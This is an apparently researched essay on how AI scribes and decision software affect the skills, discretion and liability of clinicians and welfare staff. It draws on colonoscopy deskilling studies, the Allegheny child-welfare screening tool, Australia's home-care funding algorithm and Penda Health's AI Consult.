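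The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than it looks. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have been ignoring it, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it. The results for that group are also consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

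Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a centre introduced it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal. But doctors normally improve over three years, and that improvement could hide a small loss. The colonoscopy research does not establish that doctors lose a skill by using AI, but it gives a reason to keep testing them without it.

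### From finding polyps to writing notes

People in other fields have freely applied the Polish result to their own work. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* presents it as the clearest real-world demonstration that AI support can weaken unaided diagnosis, and suggests that something similar could happen in mental health. It also describes the result as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but the study measured how often doctors found an adenoma, without knowing how many adenomas the patients actually had. Even some imaging specialists are more careful. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and that the concern comes from other kinds of imaging and from research on automation.

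Using an AI scribe to write notes is quite different from using AI in colonoscopy. Spotting polyps is a visual search that depends on steady attention, and the software does part of the searching. A scribe does none of the questioning or examining, so a doctor who uses one still practises most of her clinical skills all day, though she gets less practice at putting the case into words. The evidence about radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions is also of limited help. It concerns mistakes made while the suggestion was on the screen, and is little guide to how those radiologists would perform later without it.

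Nobody appears to have tested experienced clinicians' unaided note-writing before and after a year with an AI scribe, although Budzyń and colleagues ran a similar before-and-after test for colonoscopy. The closest evidence comes from a few Toronto doctors who said they remembered patients less well. They were describing visits they had documented with a scribe, and may have had no trouble remembering the ones they wrote up themselves.

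### Trainees and the purpose of writing

The worry about losing skills is stronger for trainees, because junior doctors rely on writing to think a case through far more than senior doctors do. Senior doctors can often manage a routine case without writing and write out only the complicated ones.

Raka and colleagues also draw on the generation effect, a finding from psychology that people learn information better when they produce it than when they review it. They conclude that editing a fluent draft will not train reasoning as a by-product, as writing did. The prediction is reasonable, but it rests on general research about learning, not on studies of trainees who use AI scribes.

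Trainees also have the most to gain from scribes in the short term. In the JAMA study, residents, who are doctors in specialist training, spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 16 fewer for all clinicians with access. This is a large relief for residents, who often write notes late at night, but it also gives them less practice. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a commentary on the study by researchers at Kaiser Permanente, who foresee an "AI-native generation" of doctors. They want future studies to cover "trainees' clinical reasoning, documentation quality, skills acquisition, and supervision".

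Studies of residents have so far mostly measured outcomes other than skill, such as workload and documentation time. According to Raka and colleagues, 47 trainees at Yale reported a lighter mental workload after two months with a scribe, with scores falling from 56.3 to 43.3 on a standard scale. Anderson and Koran-Scholl (2026), in *The Impact of Ambient AI on Resident Documentation and Well-Being*, followed 15 family medicine residents in Florida. Their documentation time fell from about 11 minutes per patient to about 8, and their well-being scores improved. Neither study tested whether the residents learned less. The Florida residents were also all in their third year, so they had already written many notes.

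### Yale's experiment with students

One experiment assessed the notes themselves. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), 104 first-year Yale medical students interviewed and examined actors playing patients in a practical exam, and each wrote a note unaided. Afterwards, 47 volunteers received a note that an AI scribe had made from the recording of the same encounter, and could use it to revise their own. Senior students then scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

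Scores for nine of the ten elements hardly changed after the students saw the AI note. The assessment, the part that most depends on reasoning, averaged 79.3 out of 100 before and 78.7 after. But the average for the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, fell from 69.1 to 59.6. Full marks required saying how long the symptoms had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes included this in that section. Some students evidently made their own notes worse by copying the software's brevity. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of mis-skilling, although one exam can't show whether the students would leave out the duration next time, without an AI note to copy.

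Nine of the 12 students who scored lowest on their first notes improved, and eight of the 12 who scored highest got worse. Scores at both extremes usually move towards the middle on a second attempt, so the AI may have had little to do with these changes.

Two-thirds of the students thought the AI note would help as a first draft, and about a fifth thought that regular use might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note. But all the students had already written a note before they saw the AI's, so the experiment did not test its use as a first draft. The result is weak evidence of what happens when students see the AI note first, as they would with a scribe in a clinic.

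None of this research covers nurses, therapists or social workers. Newly qualified social workers who edit AI summaries from their first week may have the most at stake, because they have to justify their judgements in their records. But the same doubts apply to whether ordinary case recording teaches them to reflect.

### Why some loss may not matter

A doctor who forgets how to arrange a note for an insurer loses no skill that helps patients, provided the software does it properly. Losing the ability to write an assessment is harder to justify, because practitioners will sometimes have to write one without the tool, when a patient refuses recording or the system is down.

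Scribes might also leave trainees more attention for other kinds of learning. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, suggest that students who are not taking notes could concentrate on the patient and on how an experienced doctor reasons. Although one of the paper's affiliations is Suki, a company that sells a scribe, Shafazand and colleagues acknowledge that no published study has tested whether residents with scribes build better relationships with patients.

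AI tools can also help trainees learn. In a small randomised study described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with diagnostic software averaged 52 points afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while software showed them the path an expert would take. They still did better than a control group in three sessions without the guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. But in *Learning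 curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, a pilot with trainee anaesthetists, AI teaching raised confidence and satisfaction without a significant difference in success rates.

In all these cases the learner did the task, and the software guided her or showed her what she had missed. A scribe does the task for her, so the teaching studies support tools that comment on a trainee's own note but give little support to tools that write it. *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* describes using a scribe to write down teachers' spoken feedback, which also leaves students to do their own work.

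### Remedies and their tests

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to ensure that practitioners think a case through before the software drafts anything. Shafazand and colleagues recommend that trainees produce their own assessment and plan before they see any AI draft. Some trainees already work this way. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German doctors training as GPs commonly described forming their own ideas about a diagnosis first and then using AI to challenge them.

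The Yale experiment is the only test of this remedy with a scribe. Talwalkar and colleagues think that writing first may have protected the students' reasoning, but they can't tell because no group saw the AI note first. Writing a whole note and then revising it would also use up the time that a scribe saves. Writing only the assessment and plan is more practical, and some therapists at KidsAbility chose to do roughly that with Copilot. This would keep the part of the writing most likely to train judgement, and should also reduce anchoring.

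A second proposal is regular work without AI. Raka and colleagues suggest "AI-off" exercises throughout training, in which a trainee writes a full note after a simulated visit and a teacher marks it. Nobody has tested these exercises. The Polish study gives reason not to expect too much from AI-free days alone, since its doctors had plenty of them and found fewer adenomas on those days. Working without AI reveals a loss of skill only if somebody measures the result, and probably repairs it only if the trainee gets feedback, so the marking may be the more valuable part of the exercise.

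Other educators would withhold scribes until trainees have shown they can write a good note. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises a residency pilot whose organisers made this one of seven recommended practices, and *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* proposes that supervisors decide when each learner is ready. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they got the software, so their results fit this advice but don't test it. Raka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much writing is enough. Waiting also has a drawback, because trainees who have never seen a scribe will encounter one in their first job. Raka and colleagues looked at 25 leading US medical schools in May 2026 and found no curriculum that dealt with scribes.

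One proposal is to teach students to check AI notes. They would correct notes containing planted errors, starting with obvious ones, and guess how many they had caught before seeing the true number. This would at least show overconfident students what they miss. But teaching people about AI does not reliably protect them from its mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had already been trained in AI literacy.

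## When practitioner and software disagree, who should decide?

Doctors sometimes follow bad advice from software even after training in AI, and practitioners also reject good advice. Employers therefore have to decide whose answer stands when practitioner and software disagree. Some health and welfare organisations already use software that staff may override only with a supervisor's approval, or not at all. Their reasons could also apply to notes drafted by an AI scribe, although the decision there seems to belong to the doctor, who signs the note. Nearly all the evidence on such limits comes from tools that score, classify or advise, and only some of it applies to drafted notes.

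### The case for limiting discretion

When people with similar needs receive different care depending on which practitioner they see, some of them lose out. Australian officials use this argument to defend an algorithm that sets funding for older people's home care. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes Greg Pugh, of the federal health department, who spoke to a Senate inquiry in 2026. He said that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs got "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20% to 25% of the care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Differences in need may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

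The argument also assumes that standard procedures reduce errors, and they can. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for common conditions into its record system in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, staff followed national guidelines more than 90% of the time, against a national baseline of 40%. The clinics ran other quality programmes in the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the software alone.

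In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. When hospitals across Ontario introduced checklists under pressure from the provincial government, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 of them, although the hospitals reported high compliance. A procedure may help much less when teams only tick the boxes than when they want to use it.

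The most contested part of the argument is that people make accurate tools worse by overriding them. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas usually match or beat the experts at prediction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over an algorithm's output. Discretion can be unfair as well as inaccurate. The paper cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

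Doctors don't always improve on language models either. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases on managing patients. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In the same group's earlier trial of 50 doctors, on diagnosis, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

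Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so their lead on written cases has probably grown. But a written case leaves out much of a doctor's job, because its writer has already decided what to ask the patient, noticed the relevant signs and left out the rest. The trials show that doctors can be poor judges of when to trust a model's reasoning about a tidy set of facts, but not how well the model would do with a patient who mentions chest pain on the way out of the door.

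### When does an override help?

A practitioner who is less accurate than the software can still improve its results if she overrides it mostly when it is wrong. Suppose software sorts 100 referrals into urgent and non-urgent and gets 90 right, while a nurse working alone would get 80 right. The nurse overrides the software eight times. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the software was wrong in five of the eight cases, she corrects five and spoils three, and the total rises to 92. If she picked the eight at random, the software would be wrong in fewer than one of them on average, and the total would fall to about 84.

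So she helps if more than half of her overrides are right, no matter how well she would have judged the other 92 referrals. That threshold assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If missing an urgent referral does far more harm than rushing a routine one, it can be worth letting her mark cases as urgent even if most of those overrides are wrong.

Deciding whether staff should be free to override software requires evidence about the overrides themselves, not just the overall accuracy of people and software. The quality of overrides can vary widely even within one system. Nanji and colleagues studied drug alerts and found that doctors were usually right to override allergy warnings but usually wrong to override advice on kidney doses. A hospital could sensibly let doctors dismiss an allergy warning with a click but require a reason, or a pharmacist's opinion, before ignoring advice on a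 kidney dose.

### Screeners who caught the wrong scores

The argument against constraining practitioners is that software uses only the information somebody has entered, gives no sign when it goes wrong and can't be held responsible for the result. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested the first two claims on real decisions.

Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records on the family, including earlier welfare contacts and criminal justice data. If the score for the risk that the county will remove a child from home reaches 18, the system labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

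For a time, a fault made the system read some inputs as zero, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores, though most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners had seen and done, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool arrived. They left out calls that the county must investigate by law, since screeners had no choice about those.

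The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it was introduced, but they chose differently. Among referrals with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The practitioners' decisions followed the correct score, which they had never seen, more closely than the wrong score the software displayed. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, even though they had to go to a supervisor to skip one.

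Even the correct score is only an estimate, so agreement with it is an imperfect test of a screener's judgment. But the results of the investigations support the same conclusion. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that screeners referred for investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, and for 15% of the rest.

Screeners were much better at noticing that a score was too low than that it was too high. Outside the top range, they were hardly less likely to investigate a family with an inflated score. They may have judged that an unnecessary visit was a smaller mistake than missing a child at risk, though a visit from child protection is also serious for a family.

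De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners caught the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the information was still correct. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not tell whether people hired later would do as well, so the worry about never-skilling applies here too.

A later study in the same county supports the screeners on fairness. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have led to a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9%. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and tried to allow for what they saw as the tool's limits. The narrower gap doesn't prove that they chose the right families, but it contrasts with Kentucky, where judges' discretion widened the racial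 gap.

### An algorithm that staff can't override

Australia went further than Allegheny. Its Integrated Assessment Tool is a set of questions about an older person's health and daily life, and an algorithm uses the answers to set a funding level for help at home. The tool doesn't draft anything, and HelloCare (2025) reports that the government calls it a rule-based process, not AI. But it is the clearest case of professionals who fill in a record and aren't allowed to override the software's result.

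According to internal documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), the algorithm first classifies what the person can do, then how far existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their situation harder than that of others at the same level. The department built it on data from about 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, thought it prudent to run such a funding system for a while before it directly affected funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm performed well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the result. From 1 November 2025, they had to accept the level the algorithm produced for ongoing home support. They may still override it to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such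 as end-of-life care, but the department monitors how often they do so.

The department said the change would give people with similar needs the same funding, which is again the argument from variation. Its talking points for staff included the question of how anyone would know the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer use clinical judgement. The suggested answer was that assessors use their judgement when they fill in the tool.

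Assessors can type free-text comments, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose an assessor writes that a woman has stopped bathing since she fell, because she is frightened of the bath, and that she hides this from her daughter. The comment can shape her support plan, which sets out how she might spend her funding, but the information can affect the amount only if one of the fixed answers also captures it.

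A ban on overrides may also lead practitioners to use their discretion in ways that are harder to see than an open override, which at least comes with a stated reason. An assessor who thinks level four is right but expects the algorithm to produce level three could describe the woman's walking as slightly worse than it is. The released documents don't show that anyone has done this, but the nurses who stuck patients' barcodes to doorframes are a reason to expect it.

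Nobody has shown whether the algorithm is more accurate than the assessors. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that the tool combines 11 instruments whose errors compound, and that no study has tested how well its results predict the services people need. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool among the programme features that too often hasten people's decline and send them into residential care or hospital. It also lists co-payments and rising prices as causes, so it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

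The review figures are no better as a test of the algorithm. By the time of the hearing, the department had received about 800 requests to review decisions and finished 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. People who ask for a review are not typical, however. The rules also don't allow anyone to approve a level of ongoing support other than the algorithm's, so the 24 changes may mostly reflect wrong answers on the form rather than the algorithm misjudging correct answers.

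The government is slowly giving way. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that by early July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to allow human overrides, despite opposition from the governing Labor party, and the minister had promised his own form of oversight. On 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman wanted a law allowing staff to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were correct.

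A month later a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm should report in the first half of that year. Until the law changes, assessors have to accept the algorithm's result.

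### Interrupting the clinician without deciding for her

Penda Health chose a middle way in Nairobi. Most of its patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat everything from coughs to chronic disease. Penda's first language-model tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. In an audit of 100 cases, reviewers rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5 and none as unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct, practical advice, as advocates of constraint would predict.

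The second version, AI Consult, runs in the background. When the clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. It returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up about a serious problem, such as missing vital signs or an unnecessary antibiotic, and she has to view and acknowledge it before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change her plan.

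Penda found that the timing of the software's feedback and the threshold for alerts mattered a lot. If feedback came only once the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had already explained the plan and was embarrassed to take it back. The software also raised red alerts so often when it flagged every gap in the patient's history that Penda had to relax the standard.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. Independent physicians then judged the visits from the written records.

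| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests and examinations ordered | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, and that clinicians with it still made many errors. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so they were apparently learning to avoid problems before the software flagged them.

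The evidence has two weaknesses. First, staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the model, carried out the study. Second, the physicians judged records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. A clinician who already asked about fever, but now writes it down because of a pop-up, would count as making fewer errors in history-taking. Patients reported little difference. In the AI group, 3.8% did not feel better afterwards, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

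The study also had no group in which clinicians had to follow the red alerts, so it can't show whether leaving the decision to them did any harm. It does show that an employer can require staff to consider the software's objection without requiring them to accept it. Here the clinician writes the record and the software checks it, which is the reverse of an AI scribe.

### What carries over to notes

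The argument for restricting overrides holds only if the tool is more accurate than the person overriding it, and nobody has shown this for notes. Human note-writers beat the AI scribes in the comparison that Sorin and Klang cite, and the AI notes that outscored hand-written ones at KidsAbility were drafts that therapists had edited. Good AI notes mostly come from edited drafts, so it makes little sense to treat edits as interference.

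Similarly, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which pooled 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. However, the losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while people and AI did better together at creating content. Writing a note involves both kinds of task, because arranging what a patient said is closer to creating content, while writing the assessment means making a decision.

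The right answer therefore depends on what the practitioner and the draft disagree about, as these hypothetical cases illustrate.

| Disagreement about | Who or what should usually prevail | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody said | The recording, if someone can still play it | A doctor remembers a dose of 50 mg, but the patient said 15 |
| What the practitioner saw, or did in silence | The practitioner | A GP noticed a limp that nobody mentioned |
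| What the findings mean | The practitioner, after considering any objection | The draft lists arthritis where the doctor only suspected it |
| Which facts every note must include | The profession or the employer | A surgeon wants to leave out allergies |

Discretion deserves the least protection in the first and last rows. Professional autonomy does not entitle a doctor to record a dose she has misremembered, and colleagues on a night shift need to know about a patient's allergies whatever she thinks of the template.

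The Allegheny screeners could check the score against the call and the original records, much as a doctor can check a fresh draft against her memory of the visit. Later readers of the note can't make that check, so the doctor is best placed to catch an error, though she often has the least time to look for one.

The Australian case is a warning for a later stage, when organisations base decisions on fields that software has filled in. If an AI documentation tool extracts a code or a level of need from a conversation, and the code determines a payment, a practitioner may be free to rewrite every sentence of the note without changing what happens to the patient.

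### Who takes the blame?

A practitioner who may overrule the software is usually also responsible for the outcome. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on Shared CAIRE, a British project in which NHS clinicians held mock consultations with actors. The clinicians used a simulated AI tool to help them make decisions such as whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin or advise a caesarean. The researchers tried six versions of the tool, which differed in how much information and direction they gave. Clinicians and actors worried about what would happen when the clinician and the tool disagreed, and all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

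Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing blame even for choices that developers and managers made before the consultation. They conclude that clinicians need to keep their autonomy because they will carry the liability. The MPS Foundation, the charity that funded the work, has an interest in the risks clinicians face, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

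American doctors are in a similar position. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in US malpractice law, under which physicians are responsible if they follow harmful AI advice and also if they ignore helpful advice. A doctor may well choose whichever option is easier to defend in court, and as software becomes more accurate, that will increasingly mean agreeing with it, even though she keeps the right to override it.

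Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the general pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public attention settled on the operators and pilots, although the design of the systems had limited what they could understand and do.

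Staff can be less exposed to blame when they have no right to override the software. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, told the Australian inquiry that an assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the information fits the person. Senator David Pocock asked what the point was of a decision-maker who could not change the decision. His question is reasonable where the older person's interests are concerned, but an assessor who is responsible only for the information has a fairly clear defence if the funding turns out to be too low. A doctor using an AI scribe lacks that defence because she could have changed any word of the note, so she is responsible for every error in it, including anything the software left out.

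There is still good reason to hold the signer responsible. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to accept a machine's errors when they have to account for their decisions. If nobody were responsible for unread drafts, more doctors would sign without reading. But the same review lists time pressure as a cause of over-reliance. A clinic that leaves its doctors no time to check drafts has in effect decided that they will accept them, and it should share liability for their contents.

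## What design and management choices support practitioners?

A clinic that expects doctors to catch a tool's errors can buy software that makes errors easier to find and fix, and give doctors time to do so. Researchers have rarely tested either choice on its own. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about what practitioners want, and some from experiments with other kinds of software.

### How much should the software do?

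Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025) had 38 Australian GPs try a mock-up of a record system with invented patients. The GPs did three tasks: pulling facts out of a specialist's letter, summarising a patient's record, and turning a consultation into a note. They did each task at three levels of automation, supervising less at each higher level. For the consultation note, the low level gave the GP a word-for-word transcript to turn into a note. At the medium level, the GP picked parts of the conversation and the software summarised them. At the high level, the software wrote the whole note and added decision support.

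The GPs felt less safe with each higher level of automation. Between 70% and 80% rated the medium level "safe with caution", while 30% to 35% thought the high level probably or definitely unsafe. The researchers conclude that clinicians prefer medium automation, but only 42% chose it for letters, 32% for summaries and 31% for notes. Answers to another question also fit that conclusion poorly. For notes, 32% of the GPs wanted more automation, 21% wanted complete automation, 18% wanted less, and 29% said it depended on the context. This disagreement supports the paper's advice to make the level adjustable more than it supports any one level.

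These were also first impressions, as half of the GPs finished all nine exercises in under seven minutes. The study did not measure the quality of any note. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that software might change its default level of automation with the clinician's workload or the time of day, which looks risky. If that meant more automation on a busy afternoon, the software would do most of the writing when the doctor was least able to check it.

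### Choosing by visit, by section and by input

The simplest control is a scribe that stays off until the practitioner starts it. Nearly all the trials that found benefits gave clinicians this choice. The drawback is that some licences go unused and some doctors never learn which visits suit the tool. Asking new users to try it on every kind of visit at first might help them find out.

Some tools also give clinicians control over individual sections of a note. The scribe at Irvine lets them choose which of its four sections to insert. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians there edited the assessment and plan most heavily, so a psychiatrist might take the drafted history and write her own assessment. Writing it before she looks at the draft should also help her keep the skill. She still has to read the drafted history, because it may leave out a symptom her assessment relies on. The evidence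 for this design is that clinicians at Irvine and therapists at KidsAbility chose to work this way. No trial has compared it with inserting a whole draft.

A tool can also accept several kinds of input, such as a recording, dictation after the visit or typed notes. This helps people who can't use a microphone, including the school-based therapists in Ontario. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise points out that hospital nurses would have to learn to say aloud what they are doing. In a children's ward, the software would also have to distinguish the patient from family members. A supplier that offers all three kinds of input has to test each one, because each fails in different ways.

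### A little control makes people more willing

The best experiments on control tested forecasting rather than note-writing. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people to predict how real high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by an average of 17.5 places out of 100.

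In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model if they had to accept its predictions without changes, and 76% chose it if they could move each prediction by up to 10 places. In the second, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, 71% when the limit on changes was either 10 or 5 places, and 68% when it was 2. Letting people adjust the predictions made them more likely to choose the model, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference.

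The third experiment, with 818 people, is the closest to compulsory use. In the first round, some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied. When everyone then chose a method for a second round, 30% of this group chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 12% of the group that had been forced to. Part of that gap may be because the forced group had made no predictions of their own and so had not seen how badly they would have done.

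Limits on adjustment also improved accuracy. In the second round, people who could move predictions by up to 10 places missed by 17.9 on average, and those who could change them freely missed by 20.3. People who ignored the model missed by 24.5.

These experiments don't justify limiting doctors to small edits of drafts, because the model in them was better than the people, and nobody has shown that a scribe writes better notes than doctors do. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help when people have information the model lacks. A GP who saw a patient limp has information the scribe lacks. The participants were also not professionals, and none of them had to sign anything.

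The finding that 2 places of control worked almost as well as 10 should worry practitioners more. A hospital could let doctors choose only between bullet points and paragraphs and still find that they were satisfied, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to measure how much control people have.

### Personal templates and shared records

Many practitioners want more than bullet points. Irvine clinicians asked for settings for length and content, templates for their specialty, and a way to have the software rewrite one passage, as they can with a chatbot. Jalilian and colleagues found that what intensive-care staff at UCLA wanted also depended on the occasion. For the daily ward round, some senior doctors wanted a short narrative and others a structured note. Staff wanted a paragraph giving the reasons after a conversation about whether to resuscitate a patient. For the handover from the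 operating theatre, they wanted a note that matched their existing checklist.

Some staff wanted to design these formats with the supplier and keep revising them as they gained experience. One doctor would not accept any note going into the record without review. Few staff worried that colleagues would fail to edit the notes, which seems optimistic given the research on automation bias.

No trial appears to have compared a scribe that clinicians can customise with a fixed version of the same scribe. Randomised comparisons between products can't isolate the effect of customisation because the products differ in many other ways. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* lists the effect of individual and specialty-specific instructions as a question for future research. In a palliative-care pilot reported in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes*, junior doctors rewrote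 the instructions after each visit to suit their preferences. They had mixed views on whether the notes became better or faster to produce, and the pilot was too small to support a conclusion. The evidence for customisation therefore comes mainly from interviews, including those with the GPs who gave up the Midlands scribe partly because they could not easily change its templates.

Notes laid out to suit one clinician are harder for colleagues to use. In an analysis of 200 edited notes, Guo and colleagues found that clinicians shortened, moved or removed details of patients' social circumstances, such as transport problems. These problems may matter little to the doctor treating a knee but a great deal to whoever arranges the follow-up. Guo and colleagues recommend that tools put content in predictable sections and give clinicians a simple way to control length.

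Interviewees in the Midlands suggested a similar compromise. One manager proposed two or three approved templates for each specialty, with some room for clinicians to adjust them. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* calls this "channeled customization". A sensible version would keep anything a colleague may need in a hurry, such as allergies, medicines and the plan, in a fixed place and leave wording and length to the writer. Nobody has tested the compromise, and it would still frustrate people if small changes needed slow approval, as they did in that pilot.

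A hospital can likewise forbid AI scribes it has not vetted without making everyone use the one it approves.

### Spoken doubts and links to the recording

Some Irvine clinicians wanted cautious wording by default because doctors hedge a lot, and one expected this to reduce corrections. Another wanted the tool to record what the clinician said instead of "its own version". These requests require different software designs. Cautious wording by default would have protected the woman with swollen fingers from a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, but it might also put "likely" in front of a fracture the doctor could see on the X-ray.

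Keeping hedges as spoken is the better aim. A hospital can easily check this by running recordings with known hedges through a scribe and counting how many it keeps. The experiment with summaries of hospital records showed that language models can keep hedges. But this approach preserves only the doubts that the doctor says aloud.

Some AI scribes link sentences in the draft to the part of the conversation they came from, so a doctor who doubts a dose can check it in seconds. There seems to be no study of whether these links reduce errors in signed notes, and the benefit may be modest. Listening to ten seconds of audio for each sentence of a 25-sentence note would take over four minutes, so doctors will check only the sentences they already doubt. Links also can't reveal omissions, because they are attached only to sentences that are in the draft.

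Links to the recording or transcript work only while the software keeps it, and keeping it makes staff uneasy. A respiratory therapist at UCLA did not know whether the scribe would keep audio, a transcript or a summary. A junior doctor compared being recorded to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The interviews suggest that clear rules about storage would help, and perhaps a visible signal while recording is on.

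One reasonable rule would be to keep the recording until the practitioner signs the note and for a short fixed period afterwards, and to bar managers from using it to judge staff. Deleting the recording leaves people without that evidence if they dispute a note years later, so a council could justify keeping the recording of a child-protection visit for longer than a clinic keeps one of an appointment about a sore knee.

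### Forms, quotas and time

Cutting duplicated paperwork may help more than any software feature, as the therapists at KidsAbility argued. A medical secretary in the Midlands thought there could be 50 types of referral form, and wanted the scribe to summarise the notes and fill them in. That would save her time, but it could make the forms permanent, because managers would feel less pressure to ask whether they are all needed. Someone would also still have to check the completed forms.

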